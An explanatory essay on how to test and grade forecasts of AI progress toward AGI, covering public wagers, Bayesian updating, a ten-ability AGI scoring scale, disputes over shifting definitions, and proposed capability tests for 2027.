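In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 that real US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession can't win the wager. MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of winning is 20%. The terms are very clear, but they measure economic growth, and very capable AI could exist for years without such growth if regulation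 or a shortage of power stations held the economy back.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager about investors, which doesn't test whether a model can learn a job. One side wins $25,000 if the market crashes by the end of 2026 and pays $5,000 if it doesn't, so it breaks even if the chance of a crash is about 17%. The other side has already asked for the $5,000.

Real work makes a better test than a list of exam questions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes spending 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI systems to complete each of three tasks that people had done at Epoch, and forecasts when the systems will succeed. Such tasks require planning and taste, which many benchmarks don't test. But an hour may be too short to find good scaffolding, so a failure could be the tester's fault.

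Stated conditions matter most when a result is close. *Hurtling through 2026* checks a forecaster's dated predictions halfway through the year, with two AI models as graders. One prediction was about making a computer game from a one-paragraph prompt. The graders rated this as probably done already, citing games that sellers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspects that most of those games took much more human work than writing one paragraph. Because the prediction specified the prompt length, it at least gives readers something definite to check.

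Measuring reliability also takes more trials than people tend to expect. An agent that makes a mistake on 3% of reports has a 54% chance of completing 20 reports without a mistake. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs to see about 300 reports in a row without a mistake.

### How much a result should change a belief

To update, a forecaster multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio:

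odds after = odds before × (probability on view A / probability on view B)

Suppose she thinks the optimist and the doubter are equally likely to be right, which makes her odds 1 to 1. The optimist gave the expense agent an 80% chance of passing, and the doubter gave it 60%. If the agent passes, she multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and her belief in the optimist's view rises from 50% to 57%.

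A harder test would require an agent to learn an unfamiliar job that nobody has documented. Suppose the optimist gives the agent a 60% chance of passing and the doubter gives it 10%. A pass would then be six times as likely under the optimist's view as under the doubter's, so someone who had considered the two views equally likely would raise her belief in the optimist's view from 50% to 86%.

| Test | Optimist's forecast | Doubter's forecast | Belief in the optimist after a pass | After a failure |
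|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense reports | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Unfamiliar job | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

These numbers are invented, but most benchmark records resemble a pass on the expense reports. Optimists and most doubters expect developers to keep breaking records on tasks that a program can check, so each new record should change few minds. A failure would be more informative. For example, if two new generations of models brought no improvement in coding, optimists would find that much harder to explain than doubters would.

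Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also notes that people can expect human-level AI to take a long time either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they think benchmarks are a poor guide. Still, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher FrontierMath scores than others did, so a record score on that benchmark may be slight evidence for their view.

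Many weak results can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.33 each would raise a belief from 50% to about 95%. But if all ten came from the same extra practice at mathematics and code, they are closer to one result than to ten, and her belief should stay nearer to 57%.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 could have been strong evidence if people had recorded their forecasts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, and months later Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. Greg Brockman took Astra as a sign that AGI had arrived. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, since he had campaigned for such methods for nearly a decade. Both may be right about Astra, but neither seems to have published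 a probability for this result beforehand, so we can't tell how much it supports either view.

Dwarkesh Patel made the same complaint about skeptics after GPT-4. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) wrote that one could explain the model's success by calling it a huge lookup table that would never generalize, but that no skeptic had "pre-registered" that explanation. His own forecast in the essay was a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that language models and anything like them would fail.

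### Scoring the missing capabilities

A forecaster needs a common scale to follow several missing capabilities at once. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers one. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Its more than 30 authors include Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

The scale comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory, give each 10 points, and adapt tests designed for people. To test long-term memory storage, a user might ask the model to format a balance sheet to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. To test adaptation, which is part of reasoning, the model has to sort cards by a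 rule it hasn't been told, learning only whether each choice was right.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
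| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, but memory storage, which includes learning from recent experience, didn't improve at all. No model can score more than 90 without it, so a straight line through the two scores, which would reach 100 early in 2029, would be a poor forecast.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the scale's equal weights. He calls the scale a major improvement on narrow leaderboards, but notes that a system can score 9 points for speed even if it remembers nothing between sessions. He doubts that such a system should be called general intelligence, whatever its total score. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a model with 90 points but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

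A bigger problem for judging the bet is how to treat scaffolding. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a model uses one strength to make up for a weakness, such as a long context window in place of long-term memory. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. Optimists think that long contexts and good notes may be all the memory an agent needs, so a tester who gives no credit for them is assuming the skeptics are right on one of the main questions. A fair tester could score each system twice, once as a bare model and once with its ordinary scaffolding. The two scores could differ by as much as 10 points for memory storage alone.

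*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition's tested methods and precise comparison with educated adults, but notes that the definition is also unclear about whether doing a task when prompted is enough. An agent that checks a suspicious invoice only when told to is less useful than one that notices it without being told.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes scoring a system separately on ten faculties instead of giving it one total. Testers would give the same tests to a sample of people and report where the system ranks among them on each faculty. This would distinguish a system that is above the median on all ten from one that is in the 99th percentile on all ten. Separate scores would also show a weakness that a total would hide, but they wouldn't show how well a system does a whole job, which may need several faculties at the same time.

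Nobody seems to have kept the scores up to date. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tests so that anyone could grade a model by hand. New scores for Astra, with and without memory tools, would be more useful than most new benchmarks. Testers would need to reword the questions, because developers may have trained their models on the published examples.

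### When to change the definition

According to Musser, researchers used to redraw the line for general intelligence after each advance so that machines still fell short of it, but the leading laboratories now try to erase it.

Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that some changes to the criteria for AGI are justified. People once thought that general understanding, reasoning and the ability to learn a task from a few examples would be enough. Models now have a good deal of all three, but they don't meet his rough definition of AGI, which is the ability to fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

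Patel was justified in changing his mind about what those jobs require, because he kept the same goal. He also admits that models have passed tests he once thought decisive. A forecaster who changes a definition should likewise keep the same goal and admit which tests models have passed, and should name the new test before the next model comes out. She should also be less confident in her own judgment, since she picked the wrong test before. Dropping a test only because a model has passed it, then carrying on as if nothing had happened, is evasion.

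Patel comes closer to evasion when he predicts that in 2030 he will say models still need "X, Y, and Z" before they can earn trillions. He can't be expected to know every obstacle in advance, but until he names them, the only way to prove him wrong is with his revenue figure.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of evasion. Marcus helped write the definition with ten abilities, but after Astra's release he turned to a list of ten much harder tasks, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The accusation is only partly fair. Marcus had published the harder list in December 2024, ten months before the definition and long before Astra, so he didn't invent it to keep Astra out. But anyone with two definitions can choose the more convenient one after each result, and he would be more persuasive if he said which he would accept.

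Lowering the bar for AGI can also be evasion. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* reports that Jensen Huang, while running Nvidia, announced AGI twice in six months. In March, when an interviewer asked him about an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company, he said AGI had been achieved. In September, he said it had arrived with Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test in their September claims, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

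Dividing AGI into levels can make these arguments less heated. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a Google DeepMind scale on which current systems count as "emerging" AGI but not yet "competent" AGI. People can then argue about which level a system has reached, rather than whether it is fully equivalent to a human or nothing special.

### The wager between Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024 Marcus made a public wager with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

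- Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it.
- Do the same for a new novel.
- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
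- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, also with little or no help.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again with little or no help.
- Turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a program can check.

The wager sets more conditions than most. It allows each task about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The systems can have some tailoring, but Brundage can't use ten completely separate ones. The mathematics task has an exact standard of 20 successes on 20 papers, but other tasks depend heavily on the judges, who will have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-level book. The judges can also count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, so the result could depend on their opinion alone.

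If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. Treated as an ordinary bet, this is worthwhile for Brundage only if his chance of winning is above

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 91%.

That number is strikingly high for a list that includes a Nobel-level discovery, but it may exaggerate Brundage's confidence. Each man has promised to make his donation even if he wins, so the result mostly decides who picks the charity, and Brundage also got a public test of his views for his $20,000. The odds are even weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because he could have accepted them while giving Brundage a 90% chance of winning. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

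Other forecasters were much more doubtful. In an early forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Brundage a 17% chance. If Brundage really believed his chance was 91%, a win would favor his view over theirs by more than 5 to 1, and a loss would favor theirs by about 9 to 1. Few public forecasts disagree so sharply, which makes this bet worth following.

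Marcus wrote on September 3 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Three days later he thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Marcus is an interested party, and the judges haven't ruled on any of the tasks. The mathematics task now looks like one of the easier ones for Brundage. AGI Society reports that OpenAI used Astra to put a long proposed proof into a form that a program could check, although that was only one proof and the task requires 20 out of 20.

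Brundage probably needs much more than that. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the ten tasks would test the limits of the most proficient people. Even if AI could do the other six perfectly, Brundage would need two of those four. If AI did the mathematics task, it would still have to produce a prizewinning book, screenplay or discovery. Brundage could lose even if AI could do nearly all office work, so a loss would be strong evidence against his timing but only weak evidence against the claim that present methods can eventually suffice.

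### Graded forecasts

A detailed forecast is easier to grade than a vague one but more likely to be wrong. Eli Lifland accepts this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, which describes, with numbers, how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category before averaging across categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

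The individual grades are more useful than the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score reached only 74.5%, which was a record but still evidence against the scenario because it fell so far short of the prediction. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded the forecast of $18 billion, reaching about $20 billion.

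This also explains how forecasters can sensibly push back their dates for AGI in a year of record scores. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines over 2025 because progress was slower than its members had expected.

Some of the scenario's predictions for 2026 have become testable since those grades were given. It predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue, and Anthropic's had reached $67.8 billion by the third quarter. It also predicted that AI would speed up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of the year. METR's October estimate for Anthropic is also 1.9, but it measures the rise in models' scores, so the match is partly a coincidence.

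Another prediction may be impossible to grade. In a model of progress at the scenario's pace, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, but METR doesn't trust its current tasks above 16 hours. Forecasters need to choose tests that will still work if the forecast is right.

Graders can also revise their estimate of the starting point. One grader explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that the research speed-up got a low grade mostly because graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, and much less because improvement since then had been slow. Publishing the starting estimate with the forecast makes such a revision easy to see.

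Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions, so consistently expecting faster or slower progress would not have corrected them all. A blogger at Planned Obsolescence registered forecasts for 2025 that were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on revenue. The same blogger made new forecasts in January 2026, and the blog's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) says that those for software engineering looked much too conservative within weeks.

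The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its June survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put AGI at 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts who underestimate benchmark progress may well be predicting AGI too late, too. But their benchmark errors can't show by how many years, because the hardest occupation for AI may depend on something that no benchmark measures.

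AI forecasts can differ by years just because they define the milestone differently. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Quoting only one of those dates can make the same forecasters seem to expect fast or slow progress.

Company forecasts are often the hardest to grade, because they tend to describe a distant result and skip the steps on the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI into a precise claim and gives it about a 6% chance. The author thinks the company deserves some credit for predicting anything, but wishes it had also made forecasts for the months before, which would have let outsiders begin to update their views long before the deadline.

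### A wise bet can lose

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory spends $100 billion on a project with a 30% chance of returning $500 billion and a 70% chance of returning nothing. Its expected profit is

0.3 × $500 billion − $100 billion = $50 billion.

The project will probably fail, but it is still a good bet for investors who can afford the loss. If the chance of success were 10%, the expected loss would be $50 billion, and the project would be a bad bet even if it succeeded.

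One result can't clearly show whether a bet was good. Suppose an observer thinks a project's chance of success is equally likely to be 30%, which would make it a good bet, or 10%, which would make it a bad one. Her belief that it was a good bet falls only from 50% to 44% if the project fails, and rises to 75% if it succeeds.

She can learn more from how the laboratory spent the money. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, but the first $20 billion is enough to find out whether the project will work. The laboratory can then stop early if it won't, and the expected profit becomes

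0.1 × $400 billion − 0.9 × $20 billion = $22 billion.

An unlikely project can be worth trying if the company can stop early. Small experiments and contracts that the company can cancel are therefore signs of a wise bet, whatever the outcome. Long contracts that it can't cancel make sense only if it has good reason to expect success or can resell the computing power.

### Tests for the end of 2027

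The tests in the table below are this reference's own proposal. Each needs a published cost, a named harness and tasks that the model could not have seen in training. Before the results come in, a forecaster should write down how likely she thinks each observation is on each view. For continual learning, the workplace trial with new employees would take six months, so it has to begin by June 2027. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a quicker test, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to see whether AI systems learn from experience. In July, the systems struggled to do so.

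The last two views can both be right, since agents may discover a way of learning that current methods lack. The last column therefore requires evidence that agents did most of the work on the discovery. Disappointing results deserve less weight than clear successes, because a laboratory may have slowed its research or kept its best system private.

| Missing capability | Would favor the view that present methods suffice | Would favor the view that a way of learning is missing | Would favor the view that automated research will find it |
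|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | An agent with fixed weights keeps improving at a new job for six months, about as fast as new employees do. | Agents with fixed weights stop improving within weeks while the employees continue, and newer models stop just as early. | Agents devise a way to update weights, and a second laboratory uses it to teach a model a job without damaging its old skills. |
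| Sample efficiency | A model learns software released after its training from about as much practice as a person needs. | Models still need hundreds of times as much practice as people, despite much larger training runs. | Agents find a training method that reaches the same skill with a hundredth of the data, and it also works in large models. |
| Reliability over long tasks | A general agent finishes 95 of 100 unfamiliar 40-hour jobs, and older models fail with the same scaffolding. | Agents finish more of the jobs than before, but still fail most of them by misunderstanding what the client wants. | Agents invent a training method that halves the failures in a randomized comparison with the old method. |
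| Skills without an automatic check | Training mainly on checkable tasks makes a model as good as a trained assistant at choosing video clips, in the blind judgment of editors. | Scores in mathematics and code rise for another year, but editors see no improvement in the clips. | Agents develop a new way to score such work, and models that train with it win the blind comparison. |
| Judgment in unfamiliar situations | A new model's gains on copied websites carry over almost fully to live sites and new programs. | Most of the gains disappear outside the copies, even after training on many more of them. | Agents design a new kind of model or training that closes most of the gap, and outsiders repeat the result. |
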